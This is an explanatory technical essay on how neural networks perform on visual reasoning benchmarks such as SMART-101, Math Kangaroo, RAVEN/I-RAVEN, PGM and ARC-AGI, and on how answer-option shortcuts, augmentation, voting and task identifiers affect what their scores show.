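The score of 0.19 percent on unseen answers doesn't show whether the network learned the procedure, because a classifier would score about the same even if the rest of the network carried out the procedure perfectly. The classifier's output layer has a slot for each possible number. Each training example raises the score of the slot with the right answer and lowers the others. If 9 is the held-out answer, every example lowers the score of slot 9, so the network learns not to choose 9 whatever the picture shows. This also explains why the classifier found the right option only half as often as random guessing would. Cherian and colleagues themselves call the failure unsurprising.

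A regression head doesn't have this problem, because a network that can produce 8 and 10 can also produce 9, so the fair comparison is between the two regression results. Exact answers fell from 29.4 percent on new instances to 16.3 percent on unseen answers, and correct choices among the options fell from 43.8 to 23.4 percent. These drops are still large, and a network that followed the procedure should have shown hardly any.

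Even the 16.3 percent is hard to interpret, because the held-out answer was the median. Training minimised the average absolute error, and the single guess that minimises this error is the median of the training answers. With the held-out answer removed, that median lies between the two neighbouring answers or on one of them. A network that had learned nothing from the pictures would therefore guess close to the held-out answer. Holding out the largest answers instead would avoid this, but it would also test whether the network can go beyond the range it trained on.

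A network may also fail on new puzzles because it has no image head trained on them. When Cherian and colleagues replaced the separate heads for each puzzle with a single one, the share of exact answers on new instances fell from 42.8 to 25.0 percent, so the network evidently relied on the separate heads.

Low image resolution may also have contributed. The networks received every picture at 224 by 224 pixels, whatever its original size. This shrinks a line three pixels wide in a picture 1,000 pixels across to less than one pixel. If two of Jake's lines blur together, even a solver that lists routes perfectly will miscount. This could explain some of the trouble with path tracing, which depends on thin lines more than counting flowers does.

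Even a network that saw the pictures accurately and had learned the procedure for every training puzzle could fail on a new one, because the new puzzle may need a different procedure. A person who can count the bee's flowers without a mistake doesn't necessarily know how to count Jake's routes. The puzzle split tests whether a network can work out a new procedure from a picture and a question, which the children could usually do and these networks could not.

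### Why success on new instances is not enough

Like flower density in the bee puzzle, some cues work on new pictures from the same program. Jake's puzzle has one that takes a little mathematics to see. With N circles, there are (N − 2)(N − 3)…(N − k) conceivable routes of k jumps from start to finish. If a share p of all possible lines is present, all k lines of a given route are there with a probability of roughly p^k. The expected number of routes is therefore about

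(N − 2)(N − 3)…(N − k) × p^k.

If a puzzle has six circles, 12 of the 15 possible lines (p = 0.8) and a question about three jumps, the formula gives 4 × 3 × 0.8³, or about 6. A network could reach that answer by estimating the number of circles and the density of the lines, without following any routes. It would be wrong when the arrangement of lines gave an unusual number of routes, but many of its errors would still count as correct under the nearest-option rule. With a regression head, it could even answer some puzzles in the answer split correctly, because the formula can produce numbers that never appeared in training. The weak path-tracing scores suggest that the network hadn't learned even this cue very well, but similar cues may explain its better results elsewhere.

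An ablation supports that suspicion. Without the question, the network still solved 28.3 percent of new instances, about two thirds of its full score. In the flower puzzle, the picture alone doesn't show whether to count inside or outside the shapes, so a right answer without the question must come from a guess or a cue. Not all of the 28.3 percent is suspect, because in some root puzzles the question barely changes between instances, and the separate heads already indicate which puzzle the network is solving. With the question but no picture, the network solved 15.1 percent, slightly less than always giving the most common answer would have.

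Many root puzzles involve counting, so if a network learns steps that it can reuse, practice on one puzzle should help with the others. Cherian and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on all the puzzles together and then separately on each of the eight classes. It solved 29.4 percent of new instances after the joint training and 38.3 percent after the separate training. Separate training helped arithmetic most in relative terms, raising accuracy from 8.8 to 22.9 percent, while accuracy on logic fell slightly. Learning all the puzzles at once therefore mostly lowered accuracy, though the network may have been too small to learn them all.

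### The challenge entries of 2023 and 2024

Challenges at two computer-vision conferences were based on SMART-101 and tested entrants on entirely new root puzzles. The entrants discussed here started from pretrained vision-language models that could write an answer to any question, so they did not need a separate output head for each puzzle.

In *Solution for SMART-101 Challenge of ICCV Multi-modal Algorithmic Reasoning Task 2023*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried to help their model, BLIP-2, identify what was in the picture. They trained an object detector on the icons that the puzzle programs use, then gave the model a list of the icons and their positions, along with any text in the picture. The model got 24.3 percent right on the private test, against 18.7 percent for the baseline from the original study. On the validation puzzles, the lists of text and icons together raised accuracy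 by only 2.2 percentage points.

A year later, in *Solution for SMART-101 Challenge of CVPR Multi-modal Algorithmic Reasoning Task 2024*, Ahn, Park and colleagues (2024) gave their model, InstructBLIP, a detailed description of each picture written by a second model. They also added features from a program that outlines the shapes in a picture, and trained on 118,011 questions from other datasets. Their system chose the right option 29.5 percent of the time on the test set. On the challenge set, it scored 27.1 under a formula that weights puzzles by difficulty.

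Both teams also broke their weighted challenge scores down into text puzzles and vision-language puzzles:

| System | Text puzzles | Vision-language puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline in 2023 | 16.4 | 21.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | 24.0 | 21.8 |
| InstructBLIP with a simple classifier, 2024 | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Ahn and colleagues, complete system | 30.9 | 24.5 |

Almost all the progress was on the text puzzles. On the vision-language puzzles, the 2023 entry gained less than a point, and the 2024 entry did slightly worse than it had at the start. Detailed lists and descriptions of the pictures were not enough to make these models good at puzzles that depend on the pictures. Either the descriptions left out what mattered, such as which circles a line connects, or the models couldn't work out how to use the descriptions.

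Roberts and Roberts (2024), in *Smart Vision-Language Reasoners*, returned to the easier test, which uses new instances of familiar puzzles. They combined two pretrained image encoders and added a layer that relates the words of the question to the picture. They report the largest gain in counting, where accuracy rose from 23.4 to 34.7 percent, a relative increase of 48 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 17.1 to 21.6 percent, and accuracy on path tracing was only 19.5 percent. To save computing time, they used half of the instances and went through the training data three times. When they trained the older combination of ResNet-50 and BERT with a budget of ten hours, it reached 28.0 percent, which suggests that longer training mattered more than the new layer.

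### From trained networks to general models

Cherian and colleagues also tested general-purpose chatbots on 11 of the root puzzles that can be solved from the words alone. The best, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 in December 2022, chose the right option in 36.4 percent of its attempts. Its explanations resembled a child's reasoning but often led to a wrong answer.

*Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* (Cherian, Peng and colleagues, 2024) was a larger follow-up by the same group. It tested models that could process images on all 840 Math Kangaroo problems from 2020 to 2024, for grades 1 to 12. The group did no training on these problems, so each one counted as new in the experiment. GPT-4o got 42.4 percent right, while children averaged 64.2 percent.

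In grades 1 and 2, GPT-4o had difficulty with the pictures. It solved 92 percent of the problems posed only in words (12 of only 13) but 36 percent of those with a picture, while children did about equally well on both. The correlation between how hard the problems were for children and how hard they were for GPT-4o was weak in every grade, and slightly negative in grades 5 and 6.

Cherian and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were relying on similarity to their training examples instead of reasoning as people do, but the evidence is less clear. A model that reasoned soundly but read pictures badly would also fail on different problems from a child. And when GPT-4o was prompted to answer without explaining, its accuracy on problems about numbers fell from 49.5 to 17.6 percent. If it had been recalling memorised answers, leaving out the steps shouldn't have lowered its accuracy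 so much.

### Competition puzzles since 2025

Newer models do much better. For *M3Kang*, Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) collected and translated 1,747 problems from the Catalan editions of the competition between 2007 and 2024. On the English version, GPT-4o got 43.7 percent right, Claude 4 Sonnet 67.1 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.4 percent. Accuracy still didn't follow the school grade a problem was intended for. Pictures also remained a weak point. *M3Kang* cites *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), a study of Kangaroo problems from four countries, as finding that models consistently underuse diagrams.

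By 2026, the best models could solve nearly all the problems in this kind of test. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) gave models 168 problems from the 2025 competition, in six grade groups. Each problem was a single image containing the question, the drawing and the options. GPT-5.5 got 94.9 percent right, GPT-5.4 92.5 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 89.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 72.3 percent. Dekoninck and colleagues have since retired the test, along with their other competition benchmarks, because scores were high and models might already have seen the problems. The remaining mistakes were often on problems that require reasoning directly about the image. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that the models may turn a picture into words even where a person would solve the problem by looking.

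These models had no separate head for each puzzle and did not practice on a thousand instances from a SMART-101 program. Their scores therefore make it very unlikely that the near-chance results of 2022 reflect a limit of neural networks in general. The scores are weaker evidence that the models use the right procedures. The 2025 competition took place before any of the four models came out, so its problems and answers could have been in their training data. Each problem also appears in only one version. A model that gets Jake's puzzle right once may have listed the routes, estimated their number or remembered the answer. Testing it on three hundred fresh instances from the generator would rule out remembering, and pairs of pictures that differ by one line would help to distinguish listing from estimating.

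## Matrix puzzles that could be answered without reading the matrix

In RAVEN, a widely used set of matrix puzzles from 2019, networks could find the right answer by comparing the answer options with each other, without seeing the matrix. This shortcut also worked on puzzles that were not in their training data.

The format comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that the psychologist John Raven developed in the 1930s. In the version that AI researchers use most, eight panels fill a three-by-three grid, except for the bottom right corner. The solver works out the rules from the complete rows and picks the missing ninth panel from eight candidates. Here is an invented example:

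| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Small white triangle | Medium white square | Large white circle |
| Middle row | Small grey square | Medium grey circle | Large grey triangle |
| Bottom row | Small black circle | Medium black triangle | ? |

Each row has one triangle, one square and one circle. The shapes grow from left to right, and all the shapes in a row have the same colour. The missing panel is therefore a large black square.

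Training a network takes far more puzzles than Raven's tests contain, so researchers generate them with programs. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), which has 1.2 million training puzzles. RAVEN, introduced a year later, has seven layouts, ranging from a single central shape to a grid with nine places. Most of the results below come from small solvers trained on pictures of the panels in such puzzles.

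### How the candidates gave the answer away

RAVEN's program made each wrong candidate by changing one attribute of the right answer. There was a good reason for this, since a solver that overlooks a rule is left with several candidates that fit. For the example above, the candidates might be:

| Candidate | Difference from the right answer |
|---|---|
| A. Large black circle | Shape |
| B. Large grey square | Colour |
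| C. Medium black square | Size |
| D. Large black triangle | Shape |
| E. Large black square | None |
| F. Small black square | Size |
| G. Large white square | Colour |
| H. Large black pentagon | Shape |

A solver can find the right answer, E, from the candidates alone. Six of them are large, six are black and five are squares, and E is the only large black square. E is also one change away from each of the other seven, while no other candidate is one change away from more than three.

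Hu and colleagues (2021) and Benny and colleagues (2021) separately exposed the problem by training networks on the candidate answers alone. According to *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Yang and Kunda, 2023), these networks reached accuracies from just over 70 percent to more than 90 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Some scored higher than models that had been given the whole puzzle.

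A network can therefore reach high accuracy on fresh RAVEN puzzles entirely by exploiting how the answer options were made. A network that also sees the matrix might follow the rules instead, so the candidates-only test doesn't prove that every successful network used this shortcut. But we can't tell from a high RAVEN score whether a network followed the rules or used the shortcut.

### New candidates for the same matrices

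Hu and colleagues repaired RAVEN by keeping its matrices and replacing the candidates, and called the new set I-RAVEN. For each puzzle, a program picks three attributes and one wrong value for each. It then makes all 2³ = 8 combinations of the right and wrong values. In the example, each candidate could be square or circular, large or medium, and black or grey. Each value appears in exactly four candidates, and each candidate differs from exactly three others in only one attribute. The same eight candidates would also suit a matrix whose answer was a medium grey circle, so comparing them doesn't reveal which one is right.

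In Benny and colleagues' version, RAVEN-FAIR, the program starts with the right answer, then repeatedly picks an existing candidate at random and alters one attribute to make another, until there are eight. Yang and Kunda warn that a solver could still do better than chance over many puzzles by picking the candidate with the most close relatives. The right answer is there from the start, so it has the most chances to be picked and altered. A short calculation supports the warning. If two candidates are linked when one was made from the other, the right answer has about 2.6 links on average, compared with 1.75 across all eight candidates.

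When networks were given only the candidate answers from the repaired sets, their accuracy fell below 20 percent. It could stay slightly above the chance level of 12.5 percent if some values appear in correct answers more often than others, for example if the last panel tends to contain large shapes.

I-RAVEN, the repaired set, should be easier than RAVEN for a solver that follows the rules, because its wrong candidates differ more from the right answer. Every wrong candidate in RAVEN differs from it in one attribute, but four of the seven in I-RAVEN differ in two or three. In *DIO*, Yuan and Song (2025) list scores on both sets for several solvers that were given the whole puzzle. SAVIR-T rose from 94.0 percent on RAVEN to 98.1 percent on I-RAVEN, and PrAE rose from 65.0 to 77.0 percent. CoPINet fell from 53.0 to 22.8 percent, which suggests that it had relied on the candidates. The size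 of this drop is uncertain because in *Multi-Label Contrastive Learning for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2020) measured 44.8 percent for it on I-RAVEN.

PGM had a much weaker cue of this kind. In 2018, before RAVEN existed, Barrett and colleagues trained a network on PGM's candidate answers alone, and it got 22.4 percent right. Their best solver, WReN, got 62.6 percent with the whole puzzle, so it must have used the matrix for many of its correct answers. A simple convolutional network scored 33.0 percent, which is well above chance but only 10.6 points above the network that saw no matrix.

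Removing the candidate answers makes the test stricter. Yuan and Song had one version of their solver, DIO, draw the missing panel. It picked the right candidate in 99.5 percent of new PGM puzzles, but only 80.5 percent of the panels it drew were acceptable. On I-RAVEN, the figures were 99.7 and 92.6 percent. Some of the rejected panels may have been bad drawings based on the right rule. Another version of DIO judged the drawn panels, so any mistakes it made also affect their scores.

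Wrong candidates affect how well a solver learns even when they don't give the answer away. In *Johnny* (2025), Song and Yuan argue that a solver learns how strict to be from the wrong candidates it has to reject. When they trained their solver with extra wrong candidates, taken from a learned collection of picture features, its accuracy on PGM rose from 98.2 to 99.0 percent. Małkiński and Mańdziuk instead left wrongly completed matrices out of part of the training of a solver called SCL, and its accuracy on I-RAVEN fell from about 96 to 58 percent.

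### Holding out the rules

Good candidate answers make a puzzle harder to solve without the matrix, but a network can still do well on new puzzles by learning particular combinations of rules. Barrett and colleagues designed PGM to test for this. They describe each rule as a triple of a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. For example, "progression, shape, colour" means that the shapes get steadily darker or lighter. Each puzzle uses one to four of the 29 possible triples.

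PGM splits its puzzles into training and test sets in eight ways, and all but the first leave something about the rules or their values out of the training puzzles. The table shows the percent accuracy of WReN (2018) and DIO (2025) on the test puzzles. Guessing would again give 12.5 percent. The last column shows DIO's accuracy when it was also given labels during training that named the rules in each puzzle.

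| What the solver doesn't see in training | WReN | DIO | DIO with rule labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The particular test puzzles | 62.6 | 98.1 | 99.6 |
| Every second value of size and colour | 64.4 | 82.0 | 93.2 |
| The upper half of the size and colour values | 17.2 | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| 40 of the 400 possible pairs of triples | 41.9 | 45.5 | 98.3 |
| 4 of the 20 possible pairs of attributes | 27.2 | 29.9 | 98.3 |
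| 7 of the 29 triples | 19.0 | 23.3 | 28.8 |
| Any rule about the type of line | 14.4 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 12.5 | 13.6 | 14.4 |

In the shape-colour split, WReN got 59.1 percent right on new puzzles of the kind it had trained on, and 12.5 percent on the held-out kind. Barrett and colleagues caution against comparing scores between splits, because the test puzzles may differ in difficulty, but that is unlikely to explain drops this large.

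The held-out pairs of triples test whether a solver can combine two rules it has practised only in separate puzzles. If it had learned a separate procedure for each rule, it could apply one after the other. Trained without rule labels, DIO got fewer than half of these puzzles right, compared with 98.1 percent of ordinary fresh puzzles. With the labels, it got almost all of them right, and Song and Yuan's other solver, Johnny, did about as well with similar labels. So these networks could combine familiar rules, but training them only to pick the right answer didn't teach them to do so reliably. Rule labels had already helped WReN in 2018, raising its score on these puzzles from 41.9 to 56.3 percent.

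The labels did little to help solvers with rules that were missing from the training puzzles. One reason may be that the solvers had learned to ignore what they later needed. In the shape-colour split, the colours of the shapes never matter during training. They are either constant or vary at random as a distraction, so a solver does better if it ignores them. Barrett and colleagues point out that a person who can apply a rule to the colours of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colours of shapes. For puzzles that used the upper half of the size and colour values, they suspect instead that WReN couldn't properly perceive values it hadn't seen in training.

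Małkiński and Mańdziuk extended I-RAVEN in 2025 with A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh, which test whether solvers can transfer rules to unfamiliar attributes, layouts and drawing styles. I-RAVEN-X, another 2025 extension, tests generalization and robustness in language models and reasoning models. Lymperaiou and colleagues draw partly on these sets for their finding that rules often don't carry over to new renderings, but they give no scores, so it is hard to tell how large the failures were.

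### Flipping every panel the same way

In their 2020 study, Małkiński and Mańdziuk also augmented matrix puzzles, which they believed nobody had done before. They flipped the pictures, rotated them by a random angle or transposed them (swapped their pixel rows and columns). They also used a "roll", which shifts a picture so that whatever leaves one edge comes back at the opposite one, and a "grid shuffle", which cuts it into four or nine tiles and rearranges them. They applied each alteration equally to all 16 pictures of a puzzle, the eight panels and the eight candidates, and kept the panels in their places in the matrix.

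One shared alteration usually keeps the rule because the rule concerns how the panels relate to each other. Suppose the third panel in a row has shapes only in the places that are occupied in both of the first two:

| | First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Top left, top right | Top right, bottom left | Top right |
| All three mirrored | Top right, top left | Top left, bottom right | Top left |
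| Only the second mirrored | Top left, top right | Top left, bottom right | Top right |

The rule still holds when all three panels are mirrored. When only the second is mirrored, the first two panels share the top left place, but the third has its shape at the top right. In general, if A and B are the sets of occupied places and T rearranges the places, T(A ∩ B) = T(A) ∩ T(B). The same T has to apply to both sets. (Separate alterations are sometimes harmless. The angle of a shape is a deliberate distraction in RAVEN, so a developer could turn each panel with a single central shape by a different amount.)

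Rules about movement need more care, as they do in ARC. If the program mirrors the matrix and the candidates together, the correct candidate stays correct, but a rule label such as "moves right" becomes false. A grid shuffle can turn a steady movement into jumps that no longer look like a progression.

Angles raise a similar problem. Yang and Kunda describe a two-by-two puzzle from a generator called IMak, in which the main shape turns 45 degrees counterclockwise along the row and 90 degrees counterclockwise down the column, so the shape in the missing panel is turned by 135 degrees. Rotating every panel by another 30 degrees leaves these turns unchanged, but mirroring every panel makes them clockwise. In PGM, some rules concern the direction of lines. Turning every panel by 90 degrees swaps vertical and horizontal lines consistently, but turning them by 30 degrees produces directions that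 never occur in the test puzzles.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk measured the benefit on I-RAVEN. They first trained each solver to identify a puzzle's rules and to produce similar representations for matrices that share a rule. They then trained a small output layer to pick the answer. The table shows the mean accuracy and standard deviation over four runs, in percent.

| Solver | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
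|---|---|---|
| SCL | 95.7 ± 0.5 | 96.8 ± 0.4 |
| HriNet | 56.2 ± 1.5 | 65.7 ± 2.4 |
| CoPINet | 57.1 ± 0.4 | 58.0 ± 0.4 |

Only HriNet gained much from augmentation, mostly on the simplest layout, a single central shape, where its accuracy rose from 78.9 to 94.4 percent. On the layout with a small grid of shapes inside a larger shape, its accuracy rose only from 42.9 to 45.8 percent. SCL benefited far more from information about the rules than from augmentation. Adding detailed rule labels to ordinary training, without augmentation, raised its accuracy from 82.8 to 95.9 percent.

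Augmentation of this kind couldn't have removed the shortcut from the original RAVEN. Flipping all eight candidates in the first example still leaves the large black square with the most common size, colour and shape. A network trained on any number of flipped copies could still use the shortcut, and so could one trained on new puzzles from RAVEN's program. To remove the shortcut, Hu and colleagues had to change how the program made the wrong answers.

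## What flips, rotations and recolourings do for solvers trained on grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 has only 400 training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks, so developers of small solvers add flipped, rotated and recoloured copies. Two small solvers made this approach well known in 2025. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore lab Sapient, appeared in June with 27 million parameters. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), presented in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), followed in October with 7 million. *Less is More* took first place among the papers in the 2025 ARC Prize competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. Neither solver trains on ordinary text or photographs. Each receives a grid as a sequence of 900 codes, one for each cell of a 30 by 30 canvas.

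### How HRM and TRM handle a task

Take the task in which objects fall to the bottom of the grid, and suppose it has three demonstration pairs and one test input. HRM and TRM deal with it like this:

1. A program makes about 1,000 altered copies of the task by flipping, rotating and recolouring its grids.
2. The program gives the original and every copy a separate identifier. The network has a vector of 512 learnable numbers for each identifier.
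3. In training, the network receives one input grid and one vector, and has to produce the output grid. Its errors adjust both the vector and the weights that all tasks share.
4. To answer the task, the network receives the test input in each of its altered forms, along with the matching vector.
5. The program reverses the alteration in each predicted grid and counts how often each grid occurs. The two most common grids are the solver's two answers.

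The network isn't given the demonstration pairs when it answers, so the vector has to supply the rule, which can differ from copy to copy. For an evaluation task, the only source for that rule is the task's demonstration pairs, so HRM and TRM train on those pairs but not on the test outputs. Every ARC solver may use the demonstrations, so this doesn't leak the answers. However, HRM can't answer a new task until it has trained on that task's demonstration pairs.

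Both solvers also refine their answers. HRM has a fast module that updates its internal state several times for each update by a slow module. HRM then predicts a grid and starts another round from its current state, for up to 16 rounds. In training, it gets a correction after every round. TRM replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network. The network repeats z ← net(x, y, z) six times and then updates the answer once with y ← net(y, z), where x is the input, y the current answer and z the internal state. On the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, HRM scored 40.3 percent and TRM 44.6 percent.

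### Which parts of HRM mattered

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, from August 2025, reports that HRM scored 41 percent on the public tasks and 32 percent on 100 semi-private tasks, which are not available online. ARC Prize had not matched the two sets for difficulty, and it considers a nine-point drop to be at the high end of normal variation. It would have expected about 10 percent or less on the semi-private tasks if the developers had fitted HRM too closely to the public ones. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored only 2 percent.

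The foundation's analysts then changed one part of HRM at a time and measured the effect on the public tasks:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Train on the 400 evaluation tasks alone, without 560 other tasks | 31 percent instead of 41 |
| Make 300 copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Close to the maximum score |
| Make 30 copies of each task | Within 4 percent of the maximum |
| Allow two rounds in training instead of one | 13 points higher |
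| Allow eight rounds in training instead of one | Score doubles |
| Replace HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points |

ARC Prize concludes from the first result that most of HRM's performance comes from training on the tasks it has to answer. But the other 560 tasks contributed ten points, about a quarter of the score, and the 400 evaluation tasks may have helped each other. Training a separate network on each task would have shown how much they did. The analysts didn't have time for this, but guessed that the score would be about 21 percent, which is what the solver in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* achieves by training on each task separately.

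Thirty copies of a task, out of nearly three million possible variants, do almost as well as 1,000. This fits the earlier calculation that a variant adds little information. Zhao and colleagues found something similar for colours. In short training runs, a solver with a full table of vectors scored 49.75 percent when its copies could use any colour order, and 52.08 percent when they all came from a fixed pool of 1,000 orders. The difference is within the normal variation between runs.

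Refinement made a larger difference than HRM's architecture, mostly through its effect on training. A network trained with up to 16 refinement rounds but given only one when answering scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, likewise found that extra steps when answering helped TRM only a little, with its score rising from 38.25 percent after the first recursion step to 40.50 percent at the end. As for the architecture, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that HRM did about as well with only its fast module.

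### What the vote adds

Roye-Azar and colleagues tested a trained TRM released by ARC Prize on the 400 public evaluation tasks. Its top answer was right for 40.00 percent of the tasks with a vote over 1,000 altered copies and 29.25 percent with one pass on the unaltered test input, a difference of 43 tasks.

This result seems to contradict ARC Prize's finding that augmentation when answering had limited impact on HRM, but that may be because the two studies made different comparisons. ARC Prize reduced the number of copies in the vote, while Roye-Azar and colleagues removed the vote altogether, and most of the benefit of a vote comes from the first few dozen copies. Suppose that 40 percent of a task's copies lead to the right grid, 20 percent to one particular wrong grid, and the rest to various other wrong grids. If the copies err independently, a single copy is right 40 percent of the time,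 a vote among 30 is right about 93 percent of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is almost always right. Cutting the vote from 1,000 copies to 30 therefore lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points, and cutting it from 30 to one lowers it by another 53. The studies also used different solvers, and ARC Prize counted two answers per task.

The gain from voting also shows that TRM did not learn the right procedure for every copy of a task. TRM has no randomness when it answers, so its predictions for two copies can differ only because the copies have different grids and different vectors. If it had the right procedure for every copy, it would produce the same grid each time, once the program had reversed the alterations, and voting would add nothing. For at least 43 tasks, TRM solved some of the altered versions but not the original. Although it had seen flipped and recoloured copies throughout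 its training, whether it solved a task still depended on the orientation and colours.

Roye-Azar and colleagues tested how the altered copies affect training by training one TRM without them and another with 1,000 per demonstration pair. They stopped after 2,500 steps, about 0.3 percent of the normal training.

| | No altered copies | 1,000 altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 91.71% | 88.98% |
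| Evaluation tasks: top answer right | 0.38% | 0.00% |
| Evaluation tasks: at least one of 1,000 answers right | 0.38% | 1.63% |

Both networks quickly fitted much of their training data but solved almost nothing new. The network trained with altered copies gave more varied answers, which included the right one slightly more often. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the copies first make a solver's guesses more varied and only later improve its best guess. The evidence is thin, since 1.63 percent of 400 tasks is six or seven, and a fully trained network might behave differently.

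### A memorised pattern or a stored program?

Roye-Azar and colleagues also kept the vote but changed the identifiers. TRM solved none of the 400 tasks, whether they gave every task the same blank identifier or gave each one a random wrong identifier.

TRM therefore can't work without the right identifier, because the network has no other information about the rule. A person who saw the test input and none of the demonstrations would fail too, so the failure doesn't show what the identifier's vector contains. Roye-Azar and colleagues add that the evaluation identifiers don't overlap with the training identifiers. They may not overlap with the identifiers of tasks in ARC's training set, but the network must have trained on the evaluation identifiers through the demonstration pairs. Otherwise, their vectors would have been as useless as random ones.

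Such a solver may have memorised patterns that fit a task's demonstration pairs in a particular orientation and colouring, which it retrieves using the task's identifier. These patterns would give the right output when the test input resembles the demonstrations. Or training may have written into the weights and the vector a program for the task that gives the right output for any input. ARC Prize attributes most of HRM's performance to memorising solutions to specific tasks, but it also compares training on the demonstration pairs to writing a program in the network's weights. Roye-Azar and colleagues hypothesise a mixture of the two, in which the identifier retrieves a program and the shared network runs it, but they didn't examine the network's internal activity.

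Simple recall of the answers can't explain the scores, because the test outputs weren't in the training data. But a correct answer on one more grid can't distinguish a program from a memorised pattern. Three kinds of experiment would tell us more:

- *New inputs for the same task.* Researchers could keep the identifier fixed and give the network a hundred new grids that follow the task's rule. A program should handle nearly all of them, including grids with more objects or a different size. Memorised patterns should fail as the grids become less like the demonstrations.
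- *Swapped identifiers.* Researchers could give the network an upright grid from the falling task with the vector of the copy turned 90 degrees clockwise. If the vector holds a program, the object should move to the left edge. The test with random identifiers came close to this, but Roye-Azar and colleagues checked the outputs only against the original task's answer. We don't know whether TRM was correctly following the wrong rule.
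- *New tasks with frozen weights.* If the shared network can run many programs, it should be able to solve a new task after learning only a new vector.

Solvers that read the demonstrations would make the swap easier, since researchers could exchange the demonstrations themselves. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a recurrent ARC solver that stores the demonstration pairs in a memory before working on the test input. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that a similar approach had worked well on larger ARC-like collections, but that identifiers did much better on ARC itself, which has fewer examples.

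Zhao and colleagues built each copy's vector from a part for the task, a part for the orientation and a part for the colour order. A solver with these vectors got 79.25 percent on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as the 78.50 percent it got with a separate vector for every copy. Both versions also trained on examples generated from the tasks' rules, which raise scores considerably. So a solver can store one representation of a task and adapt it to each orientation and colouring, instead of using an unrelated key for each copy. This doesn't seem to work for every task. In another test, 19 puzzles were solvable with separate vectors but not with any of the combined ones, and the researchers found nothing that these puzzles had in common.

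### Training again for each new task

Vision ARC (VARC), which Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treats the grids as pictures. A program draws each grid on a 64 by 64 pixel canvas, and a standard vision network with 18 million parameters produces the output picture. The network first trains on the 400 training tasks, with extra examples generated from their rules. It then trains separately for each evaluation task, spending about 70 seconds on the demonstration pairs before it answers.

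During this second training, Hu and colleagues turn each flip, rotation or recolouring of the task into an auxiliary task with its own vector. They also shift the grid around the canvas and enlarge it, but these versions keep the original vector, which is safe because only the drawing changes. An enlarged grid has the same cells in the same arrangement, and an object at the bottom of the grid is still at the bottom after the whole grid moves. VARC can therefore learn that the position and size of the drawing don't matter. In their ablation, free shifting raised the score from 45.4 to 48.3 percent, and enlarging raised it to 54.5 percent.

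VARC also gains a lot from voting. Its top answer was right on 35.9 percent of tasks when it used one view of the test input, and on 49.8 percent when it took a vote over 510 views. Counting the second permitted answer raised this to 54.5 percent. Hu and colleagues combined several networks to reach 60.4 percent, about the same as the average person in the study they cite.

Training on other tasks helped VARC more than it helped HRM. Without the first stage of training, VARC scored 26.4 percent, so about half of its score depended on learning from the 400 training tasks. The extra generated examples may explain part of the difference from HRM. VARC also scored about ten points lower when it trained on all the evaluation tasks together, as HRM does, than when it trained on each one separately.

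Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, ran the frozen-weights experiment on VARC. They had noticed that VARC's score barely fell when its task vector stayed at random values or at zero, because the training for each new task also adjusted all 18 million weights. They therefore froze the weights and trained only the vector, which has 512 numbers. VARC still solved 17 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. For these tasks, the network must already have been able to carry out the transformation, and the demonstrations were needed only to select it. This supports the idea of stored programs, but only for a minority of tasks. Zhao and colleagues also report that their solver can adapt to an unseen puzzle by learning 512 numbers while its shared weights stay fixed.

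Deliège and colleagues then made simpler tasks with known rules. In one set, a coloured cell on a 10 by 10 grid moves left, moves up, grows in four directions or grows in eight. Applying up to two of these steps in a row gives 15 different rules. When they trained only the vectors, a simple classifier could identify the rule of every new task from its vector. With VARC's usual training, the classifier was right 11.3 percent of the time, little better than the 6.7 percent expected from guessing.

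A second set has rules such as "move four cells left and three down". The network could carry out new combinations between the ones it had trained on but not beyond them, whereas a person who can move an object four cells can also move it six. The network had learned something more general than a list of examples but less general than the procedure.

Recursive solvers can have the same weakness. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* includes an arithmetic puzzle in which the solver must find the operators that combine given numbers into a given result. The study's own retrained TRM solved 98.8 percent of new puzzles when the result was within its training range, and 36.2 percent when the result was larger. A solver with a better training method solved 96.3 and 71.2 percent respectively, so the weakness depends partly on the training method.

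### Reasoning or guessing at Sudoku

Every Sudoku puzzle has the same rule, and swapping all the 3s and 7s doesn't change that rule. A transformed copy therefore needs no identifier of its own, and a solver that has learned the procedure should do equally well on the copy and the original.

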